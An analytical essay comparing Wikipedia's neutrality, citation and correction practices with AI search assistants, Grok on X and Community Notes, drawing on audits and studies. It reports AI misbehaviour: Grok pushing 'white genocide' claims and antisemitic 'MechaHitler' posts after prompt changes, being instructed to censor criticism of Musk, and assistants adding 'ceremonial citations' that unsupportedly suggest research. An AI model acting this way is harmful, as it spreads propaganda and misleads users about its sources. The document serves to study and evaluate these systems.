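Adding one sentence of policy to PaLM 2's prompt roughly doubled the share of its answers rated neutral, while Ashkinaze and colleagues found that adding five rules changed almost nothing. Part of the explanation may be that deciding whether an editor would object to a word is harder than presenting two sides. The rating method also contributed, because the instructions for Gemini, the rater, contained the same policy sentence, so PaLM 2 had been given the criterion its answers would be rated on. The added sentence also made the answers less detailed and more oversimplified, until training reversed both effects.

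The raters looked for supporting detail but didn't check whether it was true, so the neutrality score doesn't depend on accuracy. Hoffmann and colleagues report that the trained model still invents things. In one sample answer, it stated that 18 US states had laws against partisan gerrymandering (drawing electoral districts to favour a party). A user can't tell from the answer whether that number is real or invented.

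The team also changed what NPOV means. Their version puts scientific arguments on the same level as emotional or spiritual ones, which they describe as "in stark contrast" with Wikipedia's goal. They did this to help readers understand people who disagree with them, and they excluded topics with a scientific consensus. But many contested claims mix values with evidence. Asked whether violent video games make children aggressive, an assistant might give a parent's moral objection the same standing as a review of the research. That answer could score well for neutrality and still break Wikipedia's due weight rule.

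### Neutral wording and due weight

These experiments may show that models apply neutrality more thoroughly than editors do, and Ashkinaze and colleagues give some support for this. In an article on a herbal medicine clinic, an editor changed the claim that the clinic "can treat" many conditions to "treats", which is less neutral. GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat" in one version and "provides services for" in another. It also removed the word "gimmick" from an article about a wrestler, where an editor had kept it. Some of GPT-4's low precision must come from fixing faults that editors missed.

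Both examples are ambiguous, though. GPT-4 was prompted to avoid wording that implies how believable a statement is, as "claims" does. "Gimmick" is the ordinary term in professional wrestling for a performer's character, so the editor may have kept it on purpose.

The other reading is that models have learned to sound neutral without learning to judge sources, which due weight requires. If the Brannock article said that the dam's failure killed 212 people, a model would have no loaded word to remove. Only someone who knew about the historian's book and considered it reliable would notice the fault. Changing the sentence to "estimates of the death toll vary" would make it sound more balanced but give the reader neither figure.

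This second reading is safer for now, mainly because none of these studies included a test that could refute it. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested only language, and chose a corpus in which bias can be spotted without outside information. Chang and colleagues assumed that someone else had chosen the arguments, and Hoffmann and colleagues left the question of where perspectives should come from to later work. Johnson and colleagues found the same gap in research on Wikipedia, where most quantitative studies measure only tone. Companies' own bias scores don't fill this gap either.

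A current model with a good search tool might judge due weight competently. To test this, researchers could give it a fixed set of sources on a contested claim and ask how much space each view should get. They could then compare its answer with those of several experienced editors working separately. If the editors disagreed widely, no single score could show that the model was right.

Wikipedia has a procedure for settling such disagreements, and training a model can't supply one. Editors accept the result of a request for comment, when they do, because they had a chance to argue and can read the closer's reasons. The result then applies to everyone who edits the article. With enough examples, a model might learn to predict that result, perhaps quite accurately, but even a correct prediction would come without the debate, the closer's reasons or any authority over other editors. When Claude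 and DeepSeek disagree about an article, neither has any reason to give way, and no third party is responsible for deciding between them.

Hoffmann and colleagues' writers came closest to Wikipedia's method. They posted drafts in shared documents, and colleagues criticised each draft until they were ready to approve it. The team dropped examples that still hadn't won approval after two rounds of revision, which Wikipedia's editors couldn't do with the Gaza article. Dropping them was a sensible way to build a training set, but it left out the questions on which even four people couldn't quickly agree.

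## Citations in AI search answers

Chat assistants now put links beside many of their claims, which seems to answer Heather Ford's complaint about hidden sources. Readers can open a linked source to see whether it supports the text, as they can on Wikipedia.

Links make an answer verifiable again only if the linked pages support the sentences beside them, and verifiability protects people only if somebody checks those pages. Researchers have tested both conditions.

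### Citation recall and precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, a 2023 Stanford paper by Liu, Zhang and Liang, defines two measures of citation quality and applies them to four early products. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. A system could raise its recall by citing many pages after every sentence, but its precision would be low if most of those pages didn't support the sentence.

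Suppose an assistant answers a question about Brannock in four sentences.

| Sentence in the answer | Links | What the linked pages contain | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dam at Brannock failed in 1931. | 1 | A newspaper archive gives the date | Yes |
| The official inquiry counted 212 dead and blamed a blocked spillway. | 2 | One page gives the number, the other gives the cause | Yes, together |
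| A historian later put the toll at about 400. | 1 | A tourist guide mentions only the 212 | No |
| The company had ignored warnings about the dam. | 0 | – | No |

Two of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 50 per cent. Three of the four links count as supporting, so precision is 75 per cent. The two links in the second sentence each cover only half of it, but both count because Liu and colleagues accept partial support when a sentence's links together cover all of it and no single link does.

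Neither measure tests whether a sentence is true, and the third sentence fails even though it is true. If the assistant had stopped after the second sentence, it would have scored 100 per cent on both measures but broken Wikipedia's due weight rule by leaving out the historian.

Liu and colleagues took the word "verifiability" from Wikipedia but set a stricter standard. They want a source for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", whereas Wikipedia requires inline citations for only four kinds of material.

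### Links added after the writing

An assistant can cite a page that supports a sentence even though it didn't use that page to write the sentence. Some systems retrieve pages first and mark the source of each sentence as they write. Others write the answer, perhaps from training alone, and then search for pages that match it. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier comparison of the two methods, which found a trade-off between how much of the text is cited and how often the citations are correct.

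A claim can be verifiable even if its source was found after it was written. Wikipedia's editors often find sources for sentences that others wrote years ago, and the policy requires only that the text match the source. The order matters a good deal for auditability, though, because a link added later doesn't show why the assistant made the claim.

It can also hide a dispute. If a model learned the figure of 212 in training and the software then searches for pages about 212 deaths at Brannock, it will find pages that agree. The historian's book won't come up, and the user will see a figure that looks well sourced.

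Systems that cite sources as they go can also lose track of them. Some research agents divide the work among several models that pass notes to one another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced citation errors through three such open-source systems. One kind of error occurs when a model relies on a claim that an earlier model recorded without a source. In the two systems with stronger models, the main fault was inventing information in the lower-level agents and bad citations in the coordinating agent.

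Bad citations are the less serious fault, since the right source may still be in the notes. Targeted fixes raised recall by 5 percentage points and precision by 3 to 7.

### What the audits found

For the Stanford audit, researchers put 1,450 queries each to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in February and March 2023, and 34 paid annotators opened the links in the answers. Average recall was 51.5 per cent and average precision 74.5 per cent, so the invented Brannock answer is about typical for that year. Recall ranged from 11 per cent for YouChat to 69 per cent for Perplexity. Precision fell to 70 per cent on debate topics and 68 per cent on essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam, the queries most like contested claims.

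Liu and colleagues also found that the services with more precise citations got lower ratings for usefulness. The correlation was −0.96, but it is weak evidence because it covers only four services. They explain it by saying that some services copied closely from the linked pages. When they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied passages about biological evolution that its links supported but that didn't answer the question.

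All of that is now history. ChatGPT wasn't even in the audit, because in March 2023 it gave no inline citations.

The largest study of news answers came two years later, from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 organisations in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 shared questions, then judged 2,709 answers. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that 45 per cent had at least one significant problem, and 31 per cent had a significant problem with sourcing. For example, the linked page might not contain the claim, or the answer might give no sources.

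Gemini accounts for much of that 31 per cent. It had significant sourcing problems in 72 per cent of its answers, against 24 per cent for ChatGPT and 15 per cent each for Copilot and Perplexity. The average for the other three is 18 per cent.

The Finnish broadcaster Yle described many of the references as "ceremonial citations", added to give an impression of research. Perplexity listed nine articles from the Belgian broadcaster VRT in an answer about the name "Gulf of America", including one about a mumps outbreak in 2012. When Norway's NRK asked how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, Perplexity attached 19 links but referred to only three of them. Nearly half of all the answers to that question had a significant problem other than sourcing.

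When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini attributed a claim about his motives to a Wikipedia page without linking to it. That page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a newspaper article behind a paywall, so readers without a subscription couldn't trace the claim past Wikipedia.

The broadcasters are not neutral judges, because they were assessing how AI companies used their own work and they want more control over that use. They also began each question by telling the assistant to use their material where possible, which few users would do and which gave the assistants an extra way to fail. But whether a claim is missing from a cited source doesn't depend on who looks for it, and the examples are specific enough for others to check.

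Onweller and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC provide the most detailed figures for 2026. They gave 14 models web search and 130 research questions, then used software to open every link in the resulting reports. They used a language model to judge whether each page was on topic and whether it supported the claim it was cited for.

Among the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 per cent of links worked and at least 80 per cent led to a page on the right topic. The share of claims that the page supported was much lower, ranging from 39 per cent for GPT-5 Mini to 77 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54 per cent, well below its predecessor, and GPT-5.4 scored 48 per cent where GPT-5.2 had scored 59. (All of these models have since had successors.)

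Onweller and colleagues found that models' citations got worse when the models did more research. When the team limited GPT-5.4 to two tool calls, such as searches, the cited pages supported 79 per cent of its claims. With a limit of 150, the figure was 17 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80 to 58 per cent. The team suggests that models mix up facts from different pages as they gather more material.

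Part of the drop may come from the method. When a link stood at the end of a passage, the software assigned it to every uncited sentence before it. A model's own transitions and conclusions would then count as false claims about the source. Reports with many such sentences would score badly even if every fact with a link directly after it were correct. However, many readers would interpret a link at the end of a paragraph the same way.

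Other tests have produced more favourable results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one that put citation accuracy at 78 per cent for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94 per cent for Claude with search. In another, based on 100 tasks from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65 per cent for citation quality. These tests measure different things, so comparing them with the Stanford figures can't establish a trend.

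The same paper describes the errors of STORM, an academic system that writes Wikipedia-style articles. STORM scored about 85 per cent on both recall and precision. Its mistakes were mostly inaccurate paraphrases and connections that the sources didn't make, which Wikipedia's editors would call synthesis.

### What has improved

Assistants that gave no sources in 2023 now give many, and the links from the leading models nearly always lead to a real page on the right subject. In a smaller study in December 2024, BBC journalists found significant problems in 51 per cent of answers, compared with 37 per cent in 2025. The real improvement may be larger, because the first study used paid versions of three of the four products and the second used free ones.

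Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its paper *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that none of them repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. The chatbots were inconsistent, though, in how openly they attributed claims to sources.

The remaining errors are harder to catch. Anyone who clicks an invented link finds out at once, but checking a real, relevant page for a number it doesn't contain takes several minutes, and some readers will assume they missed it.

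### Wikipedia's own citations

Wikipedia wouldn't score perfectly on these tests either. Baigutanova and colleagues estimated in 2023 that only a little more than half of the statements in English Wikipedia that need a citation have one. Citation recall can't be higher than that share, so by the Stanford standard Wikipedia may do little better than the search engines of 2023, whose results Liu and colleagues called "unacceptably low".

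That estimate doesn't measure precision, because it counts a footnote whether or not the source supports the sentence. A fair comparison would have the same annotators check random samples of Wikipedia's footnotes and assistants' links. The assistants would have one advantage, because their links usually open immediately, while checking a footnote to the historian's book on Brannock might require a trip to a university library.

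Wikipedia's advantage is in how it corrects bad citations. Anyone who finds one can delete the claim, tag it or find a better source, and everyone who opens the article afterwards sees the change. A user who finds a bad link in a chat answer can complain to the assistant and perhaps get a corrected reply, but nobody else will read it.

### Who opens the links

Readers rarely click on the sources cited in Wikipedia or in Google's AI summaries. *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (Piccardi, Redi and colleagues, 2020) found about one click on a reference for every 300 page views. In March 2025, the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults and found that they clicked a link inside Google's AI summary on 1 per cent of visits to pages with a summary.

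In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 33 per cent of people who had seen AI search answers said they always or often click the links, and 28 per cent said they rarely or never do. The institute warns that what people report may differ from what they do.

Estimates of how many people click through from chatbot answers to sources depend on who is counted. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* reports that 42 per cent of people who get news from chatbots say they always or often click through to the original source. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* gives 4 per cent, apparently from the same survey, but as a share of all respondents, most of whom don't use chatbots for news. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that one in four ChatGPT users say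 they click links.

If one page view in 300 leads to a click, an article with 30,000 views a month gets about 100 clicks on its references. Most of those readers probably want more information rather than to check a claim. Piccardi and colleagues found that people click more on references in short and low-quality articles. But if one reader notices that a source doesn't support a sentence and fixes the sentence, the next month's 30,000 readers benefit. Editors who watch the article may catch the error sooner.

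Suppose 30,000 people ask an assistant the same question and 1 per cent of them click a citation. Each of those 300 people checks a different text, and the other 29,700 answers go unchecked. On Wikipedia, a few readers can check the sources for everyone because they all share the same article. Most users of an assistant don't check the links either, but they can't rely on other users to do it for them because each gets a different answer.

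Ozturkcan (2026), in *Zero-click AI epistemic injustice and the governance of digital knowledge infrastructures*, describes the hyperlink as "a distributed mechanism of accountability" and recommends that AI products show their sources by default. Judging by the click rates, this would probably achieve less than Ozturkcan hopes. In the survey reported by The Decoder, 44 per cent of the chatbot users who click on sources said they do so to verify facts. Visible sources help people who want to check an answer, but what they find still doesn't reach the next user.

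### The fall in Reddit's share

An assistant could get every citation right and still mislead people by which pages it chooses to cite. An abrupt change in August 2026 shows how little outsiders can learn about that choice.

Promptwatch, a firm that tracks which websites AI products cite, reported that the discussion site Reddit received 3.83 per cent of ChatGPT Search's citations between 18 July and 7 August. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reports that Reddit's share averaged 0.52 per cent from 14 August to the following Monday, a drop of 86 per cent.

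These figures are estimates that Promptwatch, an analytics firm, made from the answers it collected. OpenAI has published no figures. Zimmer, in *Reddit citations in ChatGPT collapse*, notes that Promptwatch could not rule out a fault in its data collection, but a second firm's data make that less likely. Brandlight's *The August Citation Shift* (2026) reports that Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell by 88.9 per cent in the week to 16 August, while the shares of other social networks barely changed. Both firms sell advice on how to appear in AI answers, so they gain from making the subject look urgent, but they have no obvious reason to single out Reddit.

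Nobody outside OpenAI knows why ChatGPT began citing Reddit less. Some observers blamed a change on 8 August to how ChatGPT divides a question into searches. Southern (2026), in *Why Reddit's ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn't Fully Explained*, argues that the timing alone doesn't prove the change caused the drop, and the steepest fall came six days after it. Willison (2026), a software developer, tried to find out whether OpenAI had added an instruction against Reddit to the system prompt. OpenAI conceals the prompt, but the best collection of leaked prompts Willison knew of showed no relevant change.

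ChatGPT had not stopped citing Reddit altogether, either. Later that month, *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name* (Mohanadasan, 2026) described an answer for which ChatGPT had searched a single Reddit forum, going back ten years, and taken six of its eight citations from it.

The change may have been for the better. Several broadcasters in the EBU study complained about citations to Reddit, including one to a thread used to explain why eastern Germans vote for the far-right AfD. Wikipedia's editors also avoid citing user-generated posts. But for someone with a broken dishwasher, a Reddit thread may be the best source. The figures don't show which kinds of answer lost their Reddit links, or what replaced them.

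### Invisible source skew

Klonick and DiResta (2026) use the episode in *Invisible Source Skew* to argue that researchers worry too much about bad content entering the system and too little about how companies select from what is already there. The title refers to the gradual effect of routine product decisions about which sources an AI company retrieves, maintains or buys. Each decision may be sensible, they write, but users can't see the combined effect or object to it.

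In September 2025 Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell from about 10 per cent to about 2 per cent, and Reddit's shares lost more than a tenth of their value. Outside analysts needed weeks to arrive at even tentative explanations. A popular one was that Google had stopped letting automated tools fetch 100 search results at a time. The analytics company Semrush doubted that this could account for the whole fall, and suggested that OpenAI may also have rebalanced ChatGPT's sources on purpose.

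Klonick and DiResta also distinguish the pages an assistant looks up from the material its model was trained on, which citations don't reveal. OpenAI has a licence to use Reddit's data, so Reddit could continue to shape ChatGPT's answers even after almost disappearing from its links. They also describe Google's $10 million bid in August for the internal records of Spirit Airlines, a bankrupt carrier, including about 100 million emails. Google said it wanted the data partly to improve its AI models. The sale was not final when they wrote, but if a model did learn from those emails, no link in any answer would show it. They add that a source can become outdated without users noticing, as Grokipedia's articles did when updates stopped in April.

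Klonick and DiResta's word "skew" is weak because it implies that the companies have departed from some correct mixture of sources. They don't propose one, and it isn't obvious that 4 per cent Reddit is nearer to it than half a per cent. Hidden selection also predates chatbots, since search engines have ranked pages by secret formulas for decades. Klonick and DiResta concede that newspapers, libraries and encyclopedias were never neutral gatekeepers, and base their case on the fact that readers could at least see who was making the choice.

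That narrower argument is sound. The ADL could at least read why Wikipedia's editors had downgraded it, while Reddit got no public explanation, even though it had a licensing deal with OpenAI and a share price that depended on the answer.

Crowe (2026), in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates*, reported in November that ChatGPT's citations to major publishers had fallen by up to 90 per cent while their Google rankings held steady. Google keeps its ranking formulas secret but announces its core updates, the large revisions to its search rankings. To learn about changes in ChatGPT's citations, the public has to rely on firms like Promptwatch, whose customers mostly want to know how to get their own brands into the answers.

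## Grok on X: changed instructions, public replies and user corrections

When somebody changed the instructions of the chat assistant Grok in May 2025, its users noticed the same day, whereas outsiders are still guessing why ChatGPT cites Reddit less. Grok is made by xAI, the AI company of Elon Musk, who also owns the social network X. People can use Grok privately or tag it under a post on X, where anyone can read its reply in the thread.

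### The May 2025 prompt change

On 14 May 2025 a baseball podcast's account asked Grok for an Orioles shortstop's statistics, and the answer brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, the false claim that somebody is trying to exterminate white South Africans. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that Grok kept returning to the subject for a few hours. When a user asked why it was obsessed with the topic, Grok answered that it had been "instructed by my creators at xAI", according to SpaceDaily. The answer was weak evidence, since a model can invent an account of its own instructions, but it turned out to be partly right.

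xAI soon confirmed that somebody had made "an unauthorized modification" to the bot's system prompt at about 3.15 that morning, Pacific time. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that the person had got round its review process for prompt changes. xAI didn't name the person, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that it didn't mention any consequences for the staff involved either.

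It was the second such case that year. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that in February an xAI engineer had instructed Grok to censor posts that accused Musk of spreading misinformation. X users were the first to notice that case too.

Outsiders can't check whether the change was "unauthorized". Musk himself had accused South Africa's leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people". His statement gives people a reason to ask who made the change, but it isn't evidence that any particular person did.

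### The July 2025 posts

On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Users again drew attention to the posts. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes a statement in which xAI thanked "the millions of users on X" for helping it find problems quickly. The company deleted many of the posts and, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), removed a directive from the prompt.

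xAI gave a fuller explanation a few days later. The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that an update to "an upstream code path" at about 11 pm on 7 July had restored "deprecated instructions". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* adds that, according to xAI, the old code made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones.

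In May, somebody rewrote Grok's prompt. In July, if xAI's account is right, staff changed the software around the prompt, and Grok began following instructions the company thought it had retired. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that models don't "precisely understand their system prompts". A line that looks harmless to its author can therefore produce replies the company didn't want.

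### What xAI publishes

After the May incident, xAI promised stricter reviews and a 24-hour monitoring team. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub.

The July incident was the first serious test of the published prompts, and it showed that they were incomplete. In its explanation, xAI quoted an instruction to Grok that read "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison searched the published prompts and found that this line had never appeared there. Staff were copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and he urged xAI to publish each new prompt automatically when it was deployed.

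xAI did keep publishing. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison of AI companies from that November, found that xAI regularly released the full text of the prompts across its Grok products. OpenAI, Google and Meta published none for their leading systems. Anthropic published Claude's prompts and promised to log changes, but left out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use. About a year after xAI created its collection, the software directory SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* still listed it. Neither source shows whether the published files match what the bot is running.

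Even an accurate prompt would omit much of what shapes Grok's answers. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* notes that outsiders knew little about Grok's training data or how xAI had shaped its behaviour in later training. It also reports that Grok 4 searched for Musk's posts when users asked about the Middle East, immigration or abortion. xAI said it would correct this in the model itself, which suggests that the cause lay in training and wouldn't be visible in the prompt.

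The table compares what outsiders learned about the two changes with what Wikipedia's revision history records about an ordinary edit.

| | A Wikipedia edit | Grok, May 2025 | Grok, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made it | A named account, often a pseudonym | An unnamed person | Not stated |
| When | To the minute | About 3.15 am, 14 May | About 11 pm, 7 July |
| What changed | Old and new text both saved | Described as directing a response on a political topic | Some of the instructions quoted afterwards |
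| Why | The editor's comment, if there is one | "Unauthorized"; no motive given | A code update revived old instructions |

xAI was fairly exact about the times. But Wikipedia's software saves a change and records it in a single step, so an editor can't alter an article and forget to update its history. At xAI somebody changed the live system, and somebody then had to remember to update the public copy. GitHub logs an account, a time and a comment for each upload, but these describe the upload, and the person who made it may not know who changed the prompt or why.

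### Asking Grok whether a post is true

People on X use Grok as a fact-checker on a very large scale. In the six months after X introduced the bot, the most common message to it was a request to say whether a post was true, according to Indicator's *Grok, is this true?*. The main study of these requests, *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), counted those made in English to Grok and to a rival bot from Perplexity between February and September 2025. Its latest total is 1,555,275. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) took a 10 per cent sample of requests to Grok from January and February 2026 and got 47,899, which implies roughly 240,000 a month for just the four phrases it searched for.

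Renault and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 of the posts. Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 per cent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 per cent of the time. An earlier version of the study used 100 posts and found a wider gap, 54.5 per cent against 64. The fact-checkers disagreed so often that these figures are weak evidence of Grok's accuracy, even though it scored nearly as well as a professional. A bot that copied one of them exactly would still disagree with the other two about 40 per cent of the time.

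Measured agreement between models depends heavily on which cases researchers count. In the earlier version of their study, Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity gave a post the same rating 52.6 per cent of the time and opposite ratings 13.6 per cent of the time. Wack and Warren found that Perplexity agreed with 84 per cent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 per cent of its "false" ones. They left out Grok's mixed verdicts and the claims Perplexity couldn't resolve, so the higher figures don't show that the models have converged.

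Wack and Warren also found that Grok judged 51.4 per cent of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict to be true. Users doubted accurate posts about as often as inaccurate ones. Only 30 per cent of Grok's answers named or linked a source, while 60 per cent referred vaguely to "reports" or searches and the rest offered no evidence. Most of these answers would fail Wikipedia's citation rule for challenged statements, since a user who asks Grok to check a claim is surely challenging it.

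In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that reading a model's fact-check made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Republicans and Democrats reacted differently when told that the fact-check came from Grok, but not when told it came from Perplexity.

Few people besides the person asking see a typical Grok reply. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) collected 169,137 exchanges from Grok's first three months on X. Grok usually replied within three minutes, and the median reply got 44 views and no likes or reposts. A mistaken reply therefore does limited harm, but few other users see it and can correct it.

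Public replies are more useful to researchers than private ones. All of these studies depend on them, and nobody outside OpenAI could do the same work on private ChatGPT conversations. Indicator's *Who gets Grokked the most?* describes a public dashboard of the posts that users most often ask Grok to check, with Grok's median answer for each. But public replies can be deleted. Grok's account removed controversial ones in May and July 2025, whereas text that a Wikipedia editor reverts normally stays in the page's history.

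### How a Community Note gets shown

X also lets users correct posts through Community Notes, which began as a pilot in January 2021. Volunteers write short notes with links to sources, and other volunteers rate each note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X displays a note under the post only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. Volunteers can write a note on any post, including Grok's.

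To decide which notes qualify, X's software tries to predict every rating as the sum of four terms:

*predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)*

A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The software looks for values that bring its predictions as close as possible to the real ratings, then displays notes whose helpfulness term is above a threshold. It infers viewpoints from how people have rated other notes, without any data on their politics. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) explains that in practice these viewpoints closely match the left-right political divide.

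In a hypothetical case, a post claims that a mayor has halved the police budget. One note calls the claim a lie spread by people who hate the mayor. Another says that the budget fell by 4 per cent and links to the city's accounts. The same 100 people rate both notes. Their other ratings suggest that 80 of them have a viewpoint of −1 and tend to side with the mayor, while 20 have a viewpoint of +1 and tend not to. The overall mean is 0.5, and no rater is unusually lenient or harsh.

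All 80 of the mayor's sympathisers rate the angry note helpful, and the other 20 raters all rate it unhelpful. Three-quarters of each group rate the plain note helpful, and the rest rate it unhelpful.

| | Rated helpful by | Note's helpfulness | Note's viewpoint | Prediction for the 80 | Prediction for the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry note | 80 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 + 0 + 0 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 | 0.5 + 0 + 0 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 |
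| Plain note | 75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 + 0 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.75 | 0.5 + 0 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.75 |

More people liked the angry note, but their viewpoints fully explain its ratings, so its helpfulness score is zero. The plain note's ratings don't depend on viewpoint, so its score is the full amount by which its ratings exceed the average. If the threshold were 0.2, X would show only the plain note. Similarly, because of the leniency term, a "helpful" rating from someone who gives one to nearly every note raises the score very little.

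The software also pulls every helpfulness score towards zero, and a note needs a good number of ratings to overcome the pull. In practice it needs at least ten, according to Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. This makes Grok very hard to correct, because its median reply has only 44 views in total. Wack and Warren found a displayed note on only one of 5,384 replies that users had asked Grok to check. People wrote those replies, but Grok's answers are also replies deep in a thread, so most of its errors there will probably never carry a visible correction. Some contributors even treat Grok as a source, and 2.6 per cent of the human-written notes in Li and Bakker's sample linked to its account.

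Community Notes is unusually open to inspection because X releases the notes, the ratings and the scoring code. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) used them in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* to recalculate helpfulness scores for the programme's whole history. Nobody could recalculate the result of a Wikipedia request for comment, but the editor who closes it has to give reasons. Someone whose note never appears on X can see its score and the labels that raters ticked, such as "missing key points", but gets no reasoned decision.

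The formula gives some protection against the recruiting that troubled the Gaza articles. Five like-minded recruits would mostly push a note's viewpoint term further in one direction and do little to raise its helpfulness. The protection isn't complete, since De and colleagues cite research showing that biased raters can manipulate the system. The formula also gives each large camp something close to a veto. If nearly every specialist accepts a claim and one political side rejects it, a note that states the claim will probably stay hidden, whereas due weight would have an article follow the specialists.

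### Late notes and missing notes

X doesn't display a Community Note on most posts that people doubt. Wack and Warren examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about. Contributors had written a note on 15.6 per cent of them, and X was displaying one on 3.3 per cent. Many of the posts didn't need correcting, but even among those Grok judged false, only 7 per cent had a displayed note. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports a similar result from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. In NewsGuard's sample of false claims about the November midterm elections, 93.1 per cent carried no note.

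Grok took a median of 59 seconds to answer, while the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after somebody first asked Grok about the post. The delay matters because a note can slow a post's spread. Miller and colleagues cite research in which reposts fell by 46 per cent once a post had a note.

Contributors may also write Community Notes saying that a post is accurate, but X's scoring code never lets these notes appear under the post, however highly people rate them. Contributors wrote 2,981 of them on the posts in Wack and Warren's sample. Raters marked them helpful 61 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for notes that called a post misleading. X says it plans to make them eligible to appear eventually. For now, readers who doubt a true post can get confirmation from Grok but not from a Community Note.

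### Notes written by models

In September 2025 X began to let AI systems write notes too, but people still do all the rating. The largest of these AI writers, X's own Community Writer, uses versions of Grok to research posts and draft notes. In June 2026 it wrote 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of those X displayed, according to Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes at SpaceXAI. It used only 22 per cent of the raters' effort, partly because it deletes its own notes if early ratings are poor, sometimes after only three ratings.

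Miller and colleagues describe the AI writers as an addition to human work. Among posts with a displayed note, 42 per cent had no note from a person. The AI writers may have reached posts people would have missed, or people may have seen an acceptable note and not bothered to write another. Human participation may have been shrinking before these writers arrived. Indicator reports a study by Zhou and Hou that projected earlier trends forward and found that contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection in the three months after X launched Grok. The projection can't prove that Grok was the cause.

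Li and Bakker independently tested the quality of AI-written notes. They built a writer that used Grok to search and an OpenAI model to write, and ran it on X for three months. They compared the 1,614 notes it published with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same posts. Raters near the political centre scored the AI notes about a tenth of the scale higher. The advantage was smaller among strong partisans, especially on the right. Raters more often said the AI notes had good sources and less often called them biased.

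X nevertheless displayed 13 per cent of the model's notes and 18 per cent of the human ones. AI writers can add a note only after enough users have flagged a post, so their notes usually arrive later and collect fewer ratings, which lowers their scores. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the model's notes scored slightly higher, but the difference in how many would have qualified for display was not statistically significant.

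The model's notes had one clear weakness. Raters were more likely to say they weren't needed (37 per cent, against 26 per cent for human notes), often because the model had corrected a joke or an opinion.

Someone who doubts a post may get an answer from Grok and later see a note that another version of Grok wrote. Agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it looks, because they may share training data and search results. The human raters are the independent check, but they tend to judge the finished note instead of researching the claim from the beginning.

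Collaborative Notes, introduced in February 2026, is X's most Wikipedia-like experiment and has had the least success so far. Grok drafts the notes and then revises them as contributors rate them and suggest changes, and the system notifies contributors whether it accepted their suggestions. De and colleagues studied 19,146 versions of these notes. Grok accepted 38 per cent of the suggestions that criticised a source and about 1 per cent of those that expressed a value judgement, and the notes generally improved with revision.

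Only 1.8 per cent of collaborative notes qualified for display, compared with 9 per cent of notes by people and 14 per cent of notes by AI writers alone. The system treats each revision as a new note that starts with no ratings, and 41 per cent of the people who rated a first version also rated the second.

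## Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written and edited by a model

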